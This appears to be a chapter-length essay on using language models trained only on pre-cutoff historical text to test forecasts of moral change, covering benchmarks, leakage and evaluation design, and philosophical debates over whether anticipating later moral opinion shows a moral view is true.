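A historically bounded model is a language model trained only on text written before a stated date. Researchers can test its predictions about later moral views without waiting, because those views are already on record. If the text stops in 1913, a researcher can ask the model whether a schoolmaster may cane a slow pupil, then look up how opinion about caning changed over the next hundred years. Those later opinions did not exist when people wrote the texts, so they can't have influenced the training. A correct answer could therefore reach the highest step of the novelty scale.

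Training only on old texts keeps later moral views from the model, but the researcher still knows how those views changed. She could reword her question until the answer matches them, and the success would then be an accommodation rather than a prediction, however old the texts. She has to settle her questions and her scoring before she sees any answers.

### Nine centuries in one benchmark

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the first benchmark of this kind, *ProgressGym*. They worried that AI systems trained on today's preferences would entrench today's moral mistakes, and they wanted to find training methods that anticipate moral progress. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to make 18 models, a small and a large one for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, as stand-ins for the people of that time.

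To compare the models, Qiu and colleagues wrote or adapted 5,104 questions. In one, a student who has missed an assignment can accept the consequences or plead a family tragedy. The researchers condensed each model's answers into 19 numbers. Some measure how often the model favors a rule such as not deceiving people. Others measure how much weight it gives to values such as loyalty, or whether its general outlook is traditional or modern.

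PG-Predict, the part of the benchmark that tests foresight, goes through the centuries in order. At each step, a training method trains a new model on the answers that the current century's model prefers. The benchmark then measures how similar the new model's 19 numbers are to those of every century's model, with 1 as a perfect match. For each century, it takes the highest similarity to that century's model or any later one, then adds up the results.

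Suppose there are only four centuries, and a model's similarities to them, from earliest to latest, are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. For each century, the score adds the highest similarity to that century or any later one, so the total is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 3.0. If the similarities instead rise from 0.6 to 0.9, the highest is always 0.9, and the total is 3.6. So a model gains more by resembling the latest century than by resembling the earliest. A perfect score on the whole benchmark is 45.

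Qiu and colleagues tried two approaches. One follows each century's preferences. The other extrapolates. If preferences have shifted from one answer to another, it assumes the shift will continue and trains more heavily on the newer answer. They combined each approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using the century models to supply the "human" preferences, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate model to score the answers. The table shows the better of two variants in each case.

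| Approach | Score with DPO | Score with RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the current century | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Extrapolate one century ahead | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Extrapolate two centuries ahead | 30.1 | 29.5 |

A method that makes no forecast scored highest. Extrapolation helped with RLHF, but repeated training sometimes destroyed a model's ability to follow instructions, and those rounds scored zero. Some of the gain may therefore come from extrapolation breaking fewer models. Qiu and colleagues ran these experiments only on the small models and call the results exploratory.

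The benchmark has a serious problem with leakage, meaning later information that gets into a supposedly earlier model. Qiu and colleagues built the century models by starting from Llama 3, which Meta had trained on modern text, and training it further on old text. This adds older material without removing what the model already learned. They also used another modern model, Mistral-7B, to clean up the old texts and translate them into modern English. When they asked the large thirteenth-century model how God and the king are related, part of its answer read like a modern encyclopedia: "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God."

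Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the century models can reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. They found that the models gave similar answers about basic moral values across all nine centuries, and suggest that these values have been fairly stable. But the models all began as Llama 3, so their answers might have been similar even if the values had changed.

Better century models would not fix the scoring. A model that ignored the preferences it was given and always answered like the twenty-first-century model would get nearly full marks. If the twenty-first century is wrong about something, a model that got it right would lose points. The score gives extra weight to later centuries and so counts later views as better, although Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of progress. Steps of a century are also too long to capture many changes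 in opinion. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933, both within a single step.

### Starting from scratch

The obvious way to avoid leakage from a modern model is to train a new one from random weights on only old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call these "vintage" language models, a term they credit to Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher. Their model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. Kocur (2026) describes a set of much smaller Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX*, and the table includes the largest of them.

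| Model | Parameters | Training text, in tokens (words or pieces of words) | Last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 349 million | 6.7 billion | 1918 |

Luo and colleagues checked their date boundary by measuring surprise, or how improbable a text is under a model, for short descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. In the historically bounded models, surprise was higher for events after the cutoff than for events before it, while in a modern model it stayed fairly level throughout. Levine and colleagues ran a similar check on Talkie. According to Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, which quotes their report, surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

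These averages show that most knowledge of the later world is missing, but they can hide individual leaks. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie correctly names the American president of 1936, which they count as leakage. They are probably right, but Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so a well-informed person might have guessed his name. We can't tell from a single correct answer about the future whether the model made a good forecast or was trained on a stray page from 1936.

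This is even harder with moral views. A president's name is tied to particular years, so it at least raises suspicion. But people disapproved of caning in both 1880 and 1980, and a model could have picked up the attitude from either period.

Scarce training data can also leave a model too weak to work out what the moral ideas in its texts imply. On a set of difficult school science questions, most with four possible answers, TypewriterLM was right 27.9% of the time, which is close to guessing. Talkie scored 35.6%, and a modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 51.6%. So if TypewriterLM failed to anticipate any later moral views, the failure might not be evidence about those ideas.

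### How later text gets in

Kocur's audit of the Polish texts shows how hard it is to keep a corpus within its dates. The crawl had selected documents by their catalogue dates, but a separate check found 13 scans from lending collections that hold modern, in-copyright editions. None of them could be identified from the date field. Searching for modern words and dates helps, but it also matches old texts. "Stalin" appears as a surname in the Polish press of 1914, and an encyclopedia's apparent reference to 1989 was a misread 1289. Old texts can also contain genuine future dates, such as a 1908 document describing a loan with repayments running to 1968.

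Translations are especially hard to date, because a catalogue may give the date of the original work instead. Kocur found 11 volumes of Proust that were translated into Polish in the late 1930s. After the clean-up, later text from this literary source still made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus, or 9 to 90 megabytes out of about 23 gigabytes. For a moral test, the worst leak might be a modern editor's preface to an old book, since the editor of a planter's memoirs may well explain what was wrong with slavery.

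Modern judgments can also enter after pre-training, when developers train a model further to answer questions. According to its model card, *talkie-1930-13b-it*, the conversational version of Talkie, was first fine-tuned on etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and other reference works published before 1931. Its developers then used reinforcement learning, with a language model as the judge. If that judge gave higher scores to answers that sounded kind or fair by present standards, the training would have moved Talkie toward those standards, even though the texts it was trained on included no modern books.

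Luo and colleagues were more careful at this stage. They built every answer in TypewriterLM's further training from a passage written before 1914, and a program rejected any answer that used words not in the passage, except for a short list of common function words. But Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and a language model ranked the candidates for quality. The vocabulary rule doesn't stop a modern judge from preferring the more modern-sounding of two passages from 1890. A researcher could avoid this problem by testing the version without the further training, either by giving it an unfinished sentence about caning and comparing the probabilities of "right" and "wrong" as the next word, or by training a probe on its hidden states.

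### Does the model represent its own period?

Before we credit a model with anticipating later moral views, we need to know that it represents the views of its own period reasonably well. If a model produces outputs that condemn caning, it may have anticipated later opinion, or it may represent what people thought in 1913 inaccurately.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of knowledge with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies whose perspective the model should take. One asks how Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, would have described the British politician Thomas Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. Basu said Indians had started it themselves, before Macaulay wrote his minute on the subject. One of the wrong answers comes from a British government report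 of 1882, which credits Macaulay.

When Underwood and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to authentic and wrong answers, Talkie did best. It ranked the authentic answer highest on 39.5% of the questions about missing phrases and sentences, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same size trained on modern web text. But when the models wrote their own answers, Talkie did much worse than the best commercial models. On tasks such as writing a passage that fits a given author and date, its conversational version scored 32.9 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, on a scale where authentic passages average 90.

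Asking a strong modern model to write as if it were 1913 would be useless as a test of foresight, because its training data covers what happened next. Underwood and colleagues also found that even strong models tend to caricature the past, for instance by making women in nineteenth-century dialogue too pious. Compared with a caricature of 1913, any real person from that year would look ahead of their time.

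*Chronologic* measures how well models portray the past, which a model could do perfectly without anticipating later moral views. A low score is still a reason to be cautious about apparent anticipation. When the conversational version of Talkie was asked to write for a particular date, its text seemed about 13 years too late on average. A researcher who finds slightly modern attitudes in such a model should first check whether it is only drawing on the last years of its corpus.

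Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, set out four conditions for drawing conclusions from a historically bounded model. In their own experiment, 121 people used Talkie and a control group of 119 used a modern model, to see whether Talkie would change people's beliefs about the past. That is not a test of foresight, but the conditions apply to one:

- Researchers must state which texts the model learned from, whose views those texts leave out, and how the model compares with other evidence from the period.
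- The date boundary must hold for the whole system that people use, including its instructions and filters.
- Researchers must report how they worded the questions and chose among the answers. Talkie took the phrase "for a woman to end a pregnancy" to mean childbirth, so Yakura and colleagues had to write "deliberately end a pregnancy" instead.
- The comparison model should differ in as little as possible except its cutoff. Talkie's developers released a modern twin with the same design and training budget, which would make this easier.

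Yakura and colleagues also compared Talkie's verdicts with early Gallup polls on eight moral questions, including married women's work and the death penalty. The verdicts and polls matched in direction on five. The polls postdate Talkie's texts because no suitable surveys exist from the model's own time, and Yakura and colleagues present the comparison only as a rough check on whether the model sounds like its period. Five matches would be weak evidence of foresight anyway, since guessing by coin toss would match at least five of the eight about 36% of the time.

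### Moral opinion before polling

A test with a cutoff in 1913 needs a record of moral opinion before and after that date, and polling on these subjects began only in the mid-1930s. Text can fill part of the gap. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used word vectors, which place words close together if people use them in similar ways. They calculated one average position for virtue words and another for vice words, then measured which average a word such as "slavery" was closer to in each decade. In the early 1800s "slavery" was near the border between the two. Over the next two centuries it moved steadily toward vice, while "democracy" moved from vice to virtue.

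Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, extended this approach to more than 20,000 concepts over 150 years. Their system estimates how strongly people associated a concept with moral words, and whether those words were positive or negative. Its estimates correlate at about 0.67 with the associations that living people report. No one can run the same check on people from 1860, and the system relies on a modern language model and modern word associations, so present attitudes may influence its estimates of past ones. Ramezani and colleagues call their approach primarily descriptive and mention moral forecasting as future work.

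Such measures could supply a rough answer key for opinion after 1913. They could also show which way opinion was moving before then, which is just as important because a model gets little credit for predicting that a trend will continue.

### What a fair test needs

The studies described here do not include a test of whether a model trained from scratch on old text anticipates later moral change. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how well vintage models forecast in general, but a model could be good at forecasting wars and inventions and bad at forecasting moral opinion. (Talkie isn't obviously good at either of the first two. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its output cast doubt on a second world war and described 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels.)

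A fair test would first have to account for minority views already in the corpus. By 1913 women could vote in New Zealand, Australia, Finland and Norway, and campaigners elsewhere had written about the subject for decades, so a model trained on texts up to that year would not show that it can anticipate later views by favoring votes for women. Suppose that 30% of the passages about caning in its corpus oppose it. A model that opposes caning in about 30% of its answers is only reproducing the split in its corpus. Opposing caning in 60% of its answers would be more interesting, especially if the model did not give similar extra weight to minority views that later lost, such as the belief that dancing is sinful.

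This could happen in at least two ways. The opponents of caning may have appealed to principles that its defenders also accepted, such as not hurting people needlessly, and the model may have learned to apply those principles more consistently than most writers did. This would resemble the mechanism that Eriksson and Strimling propose for real changes in opinion. Or the opponents may have written longer and clearer passages, which had more influence on the training. A researcher could test the second explanation by training another model on a corpus with equal amounts of text from both sides.

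The model also has to beat a simple rule that extends existing trends, as the survey-based forecasts had to. The most useful test cases are those where this rule fails because opinion later reversed. Eugenics is a good example for a model trained on texts up to 1913. Indiana had passed a compulsory sterilization law in 1907, other states were following, and many educated reformers approved. The rule would have predicted growing support. Support did grow for a while, but after the Second World War eugenics was widely regarded as an outrage. If the model condemned forced sterilization, it would be wrong when compared with opinion in 1925 but right when compared with opinion in 1975, so the researcher must choose the comparison date in advance.

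Suppose she takes 20 moral debates from the parliamentary record of 1913, so that she isn't choosing them for how they turned out. On 14 of them, opinion kept moving in the same direction, and on 6 it later turned back. The trend rule gets 14 right. A model that gets the same 14 right adds nothing, but one that gets 11 of the 14 and 5 of the 6 beats the rule by 16 to 14, and its success on the reversals is the interesting part. However, guessing by coin toss would get at least five of the six reversals right about 11% of the time, so she would need many more reversals before she could rule out luck. She also can't test the model on reversals alone, because a model that always predicted a reversal would get all 6 right and the other 14 wrong.

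A model trained only on old texts may be unable to anticipate some later moral views because the concepts did not exist yet. Qiu and colleagues point out that old data can show a trend growing stronger but may not show how a new moral idea arises, and that new ideas seem to have driven much of past progress. The term "sexual harassment" dates from the 1970s, so a model trained on texts up to 1913 cannot be asked about it by that name. A researcher can instead describe a manager who keeps touching his typist after she has asked him to stop. But in choosing that conduct and describing it from the typist's side, the researcher may already have supplied part of the insight she wants to test for.

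## Does anticipating later moral opinion show that a moral view is true?

Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832, argued against slavery, cruelty to animals and the punishment of homosexual acts when most people around him disagreed. Most people in Britain now agree with him, and their opinions could not have influenced his. Some philosophers treat this record as evidence that Bentham's moral theory is true. Others draw a similar conclusion about liberal values from the history of whole societies. If either argument works, a moral feature's success in anticipating later opinion could also be evidence that the moral view it represents is true.

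### The utilitarian track record

In the interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the philosopher Will MacAskill says that we judge scientific theories largely by their predictions, and that we can do the same to some extent with moral theories, though from a much smaller sample. Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who were utilitarians and so held that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness for everyone, made bold claims that contradicted the common sense of their day, for example that women should have the vote and a good education.

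MacAskill contrasts early utilitarians with Kant. In the examples quoted in Vacchablogga's *The argument from predictive success* (2019), Kant condemned suicide, thought masturbation even worse, and found some moral fault in cutting off one's hair to give it to someone else. Markovits (2014), in *Utilitarianism, part 1*, also credits Bentham with being far ahead of his time, on issues including the right to divorce and the abolition of corporal punishment. She thinks this counts heavily in favor of utilitarianism, although she is not a utilitarian herself.

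Bentham claimed that slavery was wrong, not that people would come to think so, so he wasn't making a prediction. But the date of his claim still matters, as Vacchablogga explains. Suppose a philosopher in 2019 notices that her new theory denies women the vote. She will change the theory, perhaps with an ad hoc clause, so its final verdict on women's suffrage is little evidence that the theory is true. A philosopher in 1789 would have been tempted instead to change a theory that gave women the vote. Bentham therefore can't have got his views on women by fitting his theory to common opinion.

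Vacchablogga sets out the argument like this:

1. Bentham, Mill and other early utilitarians were right about many moral questions on which most people then disagreed with them.
2. The truth of utilitarianism would explain this record better than anything else does.
3. So utilitarianism is probably true.

Few people today would deny that women should vote, so the dispute is mostly about what explains utilitarianism's success in anticipating that view. The theory could be false and still contain enough truth to account for its successes. Perhaps happiness is only one good among several, or perhaps we should do as much good as we can only within limits, such as a ban on killing innocent people, that have no bearing on women's suffrage. A utilitarian could accept either possibility and conclude that the theory is at least close to the truth, much as Worrall concluded about Fresnel's theory of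 light.

It would be worse for the utilitarian if the theory were badly wrong about almost everything except its rejection of arbitrary distinctions between groups of people. That insight would have been enough for Bentham and Mill to reject the sexism of their time. But it wouldn't explain Bentham's opposition to the death penalty, and a critic who needs a separate explanation for each success will have a less plausible account than the utilitarian's.

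Still, a successful prediction supports only the assumptions needed to make it. To conclude that women should vote, Mill needed to assume that women's interests matter as much as men's, but not that only happiness matters. Modern Kantians reach the same conclusion from the equal dignity of persons, so by Musgrave's criterion women's suffrage is not a novel success for utilitarianism. A better test would use claims that follow from utilitarianism but not from its rivals. One is that a surgeon should kill a healthy patient to save five others if doing so would produce more happiness. Most people still don't accept that claim after two centuries of moral change.

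MacAskill's contrast with Kant suggests a more modest conclusion, that utilitarianism is closer to the truth than Kant's ethics. Vacchablogga thinks this would be plausible if the utilitarians' bold claims were closer to the truth on the whole, but objects that MacAskill compares the utilitarians' most famous successes with Kant's most famous failures. Kant's successes include condemning Europe's overseas conquests and arguing for representative government in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). The utilitarians also had failures. Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years and defended despotism as a way of governing peoples he considered backward. Bentham spent years on the Panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard could watch any inmate at any moment.

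Choosing examples this way can greatly distort the comparison. Suppose Bentham and Kant each made 40 bold claims, and we now accept 28 of Bentham's and 24 of Kant's. Their success rates are 70% and 60%, a gap small enough to be luck. But a lecturer who presents only eight of Bentham's successes and eight of Kant's failures will make the rates look like 100% and 0%. A representative sample would fix this, but people disagree about what belongs in it. Kant's admirers would include his general claims about human dignity, while his critics would prefer his remarks about selling one's hair.

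Even a fair sample of claims would come from a handful of people who were not independent of one another. Mill's father was a friend of Bentham's and brought his son up on Bentham's ideas. Other people in their country were also already saying similar things. The Irish parliament banned some forms of cruelty to animals in 1635, and Massachusetts did the same in 1641. Humphrey Primatt published a book on the duty of mercy to animals in 1776, thirteen years before Bentham published his main work on ethics. Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* appeared in 1792, before Mill was born. Perhaps English culture encouraged both utilitarian theory and these opinions, in which case the opinions are not evidence for the theory. Bentham said he became interested in the position of women at the age of 11, presumably before he had a theory that could have led him to it.

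People may also remember Bentham and Mill partly because their side won. Someone in 1789 with equally bold views that nobody later adopted would be unlikely to appear in a lecture about people ahead of their time. This can't be the full explanation, because Bentham didn't become famous for his writings on homosexuality, which stayed unpublished until long after his death. Mill, however, argued in Parliament for women's suffrage and wrote a widely read book on the subject. If opinion moved toward his view partly because he argued for it, the later agreement shows that he was persuasive, which doesn't establish that he was right.

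### Huemer's argument from history

A sample of whole societies avoids some of these problems. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that societies around the world have been moving toward liberal values for centuries, and that the best explanation is that those values are correct. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that recognizes people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion.

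Huemer's evidence covers practices as well as opinions. In Europe the murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval governments executed people for gossip and for stealing cabbages. Slavery was legal in much of the world two hundred years ago and is now illegal everywhere. By modern standards there were no real democracies in 1800, and now about half of all countries are democracies. He thinks these changes can't be a random walk, because attitudes on many issues have moved in ways that fit together, in the same direction for centuries, and in nearly every society.

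Huemer considers and rejects several explanations that don't appeal to moral truth. Genes change too slowly, and nobody thinks racism declined because racists in the 1960s had too few children. Local history may explain why Lincoln freed slaves, which he did partly to win a war, but not why every other country also abolished slavery. Industry may have made slavery less profitable, but women's suffrage, the end of judicial torture and the decline of empires would need other explanations, and it would be a coincidence that all these changes went in the same direction.

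On Huemer's account, people can recognize moral truths by thinking, as they can mathematical truths, but this ability is weak and fallible, and emotion, self-interest and upbringing usually override it. In every generation, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of their society's mistakes, but they rarely get far ahead of their contemporaries. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but would not extend it to atheists. Once a society has accepted Locke's position, it is easier for someone else to go further. Huemer expects such reformers to win more often than they lose, because they tend to reason better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions.

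Huemer thinks the injustice of slavery explains its abolition by making it predictable, but unlike Luco, he doesn't claim that moral facts cause anything. In his view, people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so people were likely to recognize eventually that slavery is seriously unjust. They also tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust, so they were likely to abolish slavery.

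The derivation is valid, but it works just as well without any reference to moral truth. If "more accurate" is replaced with "more liberal" and "unjust" with "illiberal", it still predicts abolition. Whether the prediction supports realism therefore depends on why beliefs become more liberal. Realism by itself implies only that people with some access to moral truth should gradually approach it, whatever it is. Huemer links this to liberalism by arguing that liberalism is a coherent outlook and therefore a good candidate for the truth. That is a reason to take it seriously, but other outlooks are coherent too, including some that rank people by birth.

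Philosophers had drawn similar conclusions from smaller trends. Michael Smith argued that moral debate tends to lead people to agree, and that the best explanation is that there are mind-independent moral facts they can know. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan 2019) challenges that argument.

### Explaining the trend without moral discovery

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, offers a single explanation for the whole trend, which would remove the coincidence that Huemer finds implausible. The explanation doesn't require anyone to detect moral facts. Most people dislike being bullied, robbed or enslaved, and they resist once they have enough power. As a society becomes safer and richer, its members also have less reason to be violent and more opportunity to sympathize with one another.

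Cofnas begins the history much earlier than Huemer. Every group of nomadic foragers that anthropologists have observed refuses to let one man give orders to another, and shares the meat of large animals among all its members. If earlier foragers lived the same way, people were fairly egalitarian within their own groups for most of human history. Farming then produced larger populations, which needed leaders and could support armies, and these societies killed or absorbed the foragers around them. The recent trend is therefore partly a return to the egalitarianism of foragers.

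Some of the decline in violence may involve no change in values. The American murder rate fell by about half between the early 1990s and the late 2010s, and nobody supposes that Americans had come to disapprove of murder more strongly. Among the Yanomamö of South America, wars account for about 42% of men's deaths. The Yanomamö lacked a way to enforce peace, and one warrior told an anthropologist that his people were tired of killing but couldn't trust their enemies to stop.

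The order in which people gained their rights also fits self-interest rather well. The leaders of the American Revolution declared all men equal but left slavery in place. In 1780 an enslaved woman, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard similar words read from the new Massachusetts constitution, then sued for her freedom and won. The French revolutionaries proclaimed the rights of man, and two years later Olympe de Gouges had to write a separate declaration for women. Cofnas asks why, if the revolutionaries had discovered a truth about human equality, they applied it only to themselves. Huemer could answer that, like Locke, they saw only part of the truth, but this doesn't explain why they stopped where they did, as self-interest does.

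A realist might also say that we perceive moral truth through empathy, so an explanation based on empathy is an explanation based on truth. Cofnas replies that biologists can explain empathy by its usefulness to our ancestors, who helped relatives and people likely to return the favor. The realist would then have to show that empathy also tracks moral truth.

Cofnas also discusses the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, who puts more weight on contact between societies. Countries that trade goods and information tend to adopt similar values through conformity, and many of them learned from the same world wars. Hopster thinks the global culture they share is now liberal partly by accident. Cofnas disagrees, because he thinks every society has its own internal pressures toward liberalism.

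If societies and movements influence one another, Huemer's coincidence becomes much less striking. He lists nine issues, including slavery, torture and women's suffrage. If each had been equally likely to move either way, independently of the rest, the chance of all nine moving in the liberal direction would be 1 in 512. But opponents of slavery often opposed racial discrimination too, and campaigners for women's rights borrowed their language. If the nine issues really form three independent groups, the chance is 1 in 8. (The grouping is only an illustration, since nobody has a good way to count.)

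Campaigners could borrow from one another partly because people dislike being inconsistent. Someone who claims a right for himself is under pressure to grant it to others or name a relevant difference. This pressure can spread rights without anyone perceiving a moral fact, but it doesn't guarantee their spread, since a person can also become consistent by giving up the original claim. The timing of abolition is also hard for Huemer to explain, because people had been making good arguments against slavery long before the nineteenth century. Those arguments may have succeeded when they did because wage labor had become a practical alternative.

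Arvan accepts Cofnas's history but thinks it supports a different kind of realism. On this view, moral truths are facts about what people need to do to achieve their own ends in the long run, including ends that come from sympathy. If oppression tends to provoke revolt, fair treatment is often in the oppressor's interest as well as the victim's. People who become more liberal out of enlightened self-interest are then responding to moral facts, and Cofnas's history describes how they do so without debunking this kind of realism.

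Arvan admits that some tyrants and slaveholders benefit from oppression all their lives, which raises the question of whether these moral requirements apply to them. Most people would say that slavery was wrong even for a slaveholder who died rich and unrepentant. We can't settle this from the history, because it would look the same whether the facts about long-term interest are moral facts or only facts about prudence.

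Non-naturalists like Huemer face a further difficulty. They hold that moral facts cause nothing and that we know them by intuition. Much of what people believe about morality comes from upbringing, fashion, group loyalty and bias, which could have led them almost anywhere. If these influences have no connection with the moral facts, it would be remarkable luck if our beliefs matched those facts. If there is a connection, non-naturalists have to explain it, and their explanation must compete with those of social scientists. A social scientist who thinks that trade makes countries friendlier, and that friendlier countries fight less, can say where to expect peace next, but someone who thinks that gifted individuals intuit moral truths has no comparable way to say when this will happen, or how to tell a true intuition from a false one that feels the same.

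This argument targets a particular account of moral facts. It assumes that people have made moral progress, so it leaves room for naturalists and for some constructivists and expressivists. Arruda discusses constructivism in this connection. A non-naturalist can also avoid the argument by denying that we have much moral knowledge, but then she can't cite the liberal trend as an example of such knowledge.

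In *Testing Moral Progress*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks what else we should observe if societies were learning moral truths. Beliefs should change fastest when people are getting the most relevant experience or thinking the most. People should also learn from the rest of the world, so moral learning might explain the world's average opinion but not much of the difference between countries at any one time. Hanson argues that the opinions of rational learners should follow a random walk, whereas Huemer thinks moral change is too steady to be one.

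A small example shows why. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a practice is wrong, and you are about to hear some evidence. There is a one in three chance that it will raise your estimate to 60% and a two in three chance that it will lower it to 15%. The average of where you might end up is

1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 15% = 30%,

which is where you started. If the average were higher, you would already have a reason to raise your estimate. So rational people can't foresee which way they will change their minds, and a long, steady movement in one direction suggests that something other than efficient learning is going on.

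Huemer thinks that bias and conformity hold people back, so his view doesn't require them to learn efficiently. Slow learners can still move toward the truth over centuries. But efficiency matters for a moral feature, because researchers can forecast moral change only if people are slow to adopt views they already have reason to accept, or if something other than reasons is changing their minds.

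Hanson suspects that the shift toward liberal values is mostly due to rising wealth. One of the two main dimensions on which national values differ is strongly correlated with average income. Countries move along it as they get richer, and an unusually large rise in wealth brings an unusually large change in values. Huemer had objected that rich aristocrats in the past were not liberal at all. Hanson replies that differences between societies often don't match differences within them. Rich people save more than their poorer neighbors, for instance, but rich countries don't save more than poor ones. So national wealth could make a whole population more liberal even if its richest members are no more liberal than the rest.

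### Telling the explanations apart

The same explanations could apply to a moral feature that forecasts opinion well. It may track moral truth, which people gradually discover. It may track which opinions have the more persuasive arguments, as in the survey forecasts of Strimling and colleagues. It may track what serves the interests of people gaining power, or what people tend to believe as they become prosperous. Or people may have adopted the views because they heard them from the model.

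To see how much a successful forecast supports one explanation over another, multiply the odds we gave them beforehand by a ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(success | truth) / P(success | rival).

If a feature that tracks moral truth would forecast correctly 80% of the time, and so would one that tracks prosperity, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a correct forecast does not change the odds between the two explanations. More correct forecasts do not help as long as both explanations imply the same forecasts. Cofnas similarly says that historical convergence in itself supports neither realism nor anti-realism. Researchers therefore need cases where the two explanations imply different forecasts.

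| If the feature tracks... | Its forecasts should do best... | An awkward result would be... |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truth, which people can discover | Where people have time, information and freedom to think | Informed and open societies settling on opposite views |
| Persuasive arguments | Where people hear both sides | The same change in places where nobody hears the arguments |
| Self-interest | Where the people who would benefit are gaining power | Growing concern for those who can't organize |
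| Prosperity | Where incomes are rising | No change after a sudden gain or loss of wealth |
| Its own influence on opinion | Where people use the model or hear its forecasts | Equal success for forecasts kept secret |

Reversals in moral opinion are useful test cases because prosperity and open debate don't always go together. If a country becomes much poorer but keeps a free press, a feature that forecasts from prosperity should predict a retreat from liberal values, while one that forecasts from arguments should not. If a country grows richer while its government censors debate, the first feature should predict a move toward liberal values and the second should not. The arrival of farming was an early reversal, and it seems to have followed military power. Egalitarian foragers lost to farmers with armies, and there is no sign that anyone had argued them out of their values. A realist can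 accept this, because people can know that something is wrong and be too weak to prevent it. But the realist must also consider whether power, rather than insight, explains some of the changes we approve of.

When isolated groups in the Amazon and Australia arrive at the same rule against bossing people around, neither can have copied the other. If they have discovered a moral truth, it is a limited one, because foragers who treated one another as equals often slaughtered their neighbors. Cofnas's explanation predicts this limit, since men in a band can gain by joining forces against a bully but have no similar reason to protect strangers. Huemer can reply that bias kept them from seeing the rest of the truth. He may be right, but if he would have said the same about any other limit, this one gives his view little support.

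The clearest tests involve those whose treatment seems to matter morally but who have little power to demand anything, such as animals, foreigners and future generations. The record is mixed. Concern for animals has grown in many countries, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone because animals can't vote or strike. Empathy or prosperity could explain it. Concern for foreigners has grown less. Cofnas cites a 2017 survey in which 57% of likely American voters thought their government spent too much on foreign aid and 6% thought it spent too little, when aid was less than 1% of the federal budget.

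Suppose researchers collect 12 issues like these, and a moral feature forecasts that concern will grow on all of them. If opinion follows self-interest, each forecast has a 30% chance of being right. If people are discovering moral truths that favor greater concern, each has a 70% chance. The forecast turns out right on 9 issues and wrong on 3. Assuming that the issues are independent, the ratio is

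(0.7/0.3)⁹ × (0.3/0.7)³ = (7/3)⁶ ≈ 161.

Someone who had thought self-interest ten times as likely as truth should now think truth about 16 times as likely as self-interest. But if persuasiveness alone would also have given each forecast a 70% chance of success, the likelihood ratio between truth and persuasion is 1. The results then give the researchers no evidence about whether these arguments persuade people because they are good.

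The influence of the forecast itself is easier to deal with. Researchers can randomly choose some forecasts to keep sealed until the date arrives and publish the rest. If only the published ones come true, the feature is changing opinion rather than anticipating it. Such influence is a real possibility when many people ask language models for advice. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) investigates whether a model's influence on people's moral views can last for weeks and extend to real decisions. Sealing the forecasts wouldn't be enough if people could still talk to the model that produced them, so researchers would also have to compare people who use the model with people who don't.

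Separating truth from persuasion is much harder. A researcher would want issues on which the more persuasive side is mistaken, because a feature that tracks truth and one that tracks persuasion would differ on them. But to pick those issues, she would have to know which side is mistaken. Many realists also don't see truth and persuasion as competing explanations. They think that arguments about harm and fairness persuade nearly everyone because harm and unfairness really are wrong. Their opponents think that evolution and social life made people receptive to such arguments. Both sides expect the arguments to keep persuading people.

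### Judging the past by the present

A historian only has to compare Bentham's opinions with later ones to say that he anticipated them. But MacAskill credits Bentham with a correct moral claim, and for that he has to assume that the later opinion is right. Huemer makes the same assumption when he describes liberalization as progress. This assumption makes the argument circular if its conclusion is that present moral opinion is true or came from a reliable process.

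In a discussion of *Future-proof ethics*, a commenter points out that we see progress in history simply because morals have moved closer to our own. People in the past would see the same changes as decline. A strict Puritan of 1650 would say that Bentham, in his views on divorce and homosexuality, had anticipated a moral collapse. The commenter adds that followers of several ancient philosophies would probably judge our morals just as harshly, even without supernatural beliefs, and that we should expect to disapprove of much that future people believe.

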